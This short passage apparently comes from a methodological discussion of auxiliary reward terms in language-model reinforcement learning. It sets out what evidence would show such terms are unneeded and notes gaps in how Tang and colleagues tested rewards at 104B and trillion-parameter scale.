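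Developers who add a reward term for length, language or proof quality usually want something that accuracy doesn't measure. With a length term, for example, they would count equal accuracy with half the tokens as a success. Evidence against that term would be a run that reached the same accuracy and length without it, or a method outside the reward, such as retraining on short correct responses, that did so with less compute.

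The claim that scale makes auxiliary rewards unnecessary needs a matched test at large scale. Tang and colleagues ran all their ablations on the 104B model because of the cost. Their trillion-parameter model structured its reasoning without the hand-designed reward, but they did not test whether adding that reward would have improved it further. They also kept the format reward throughout.
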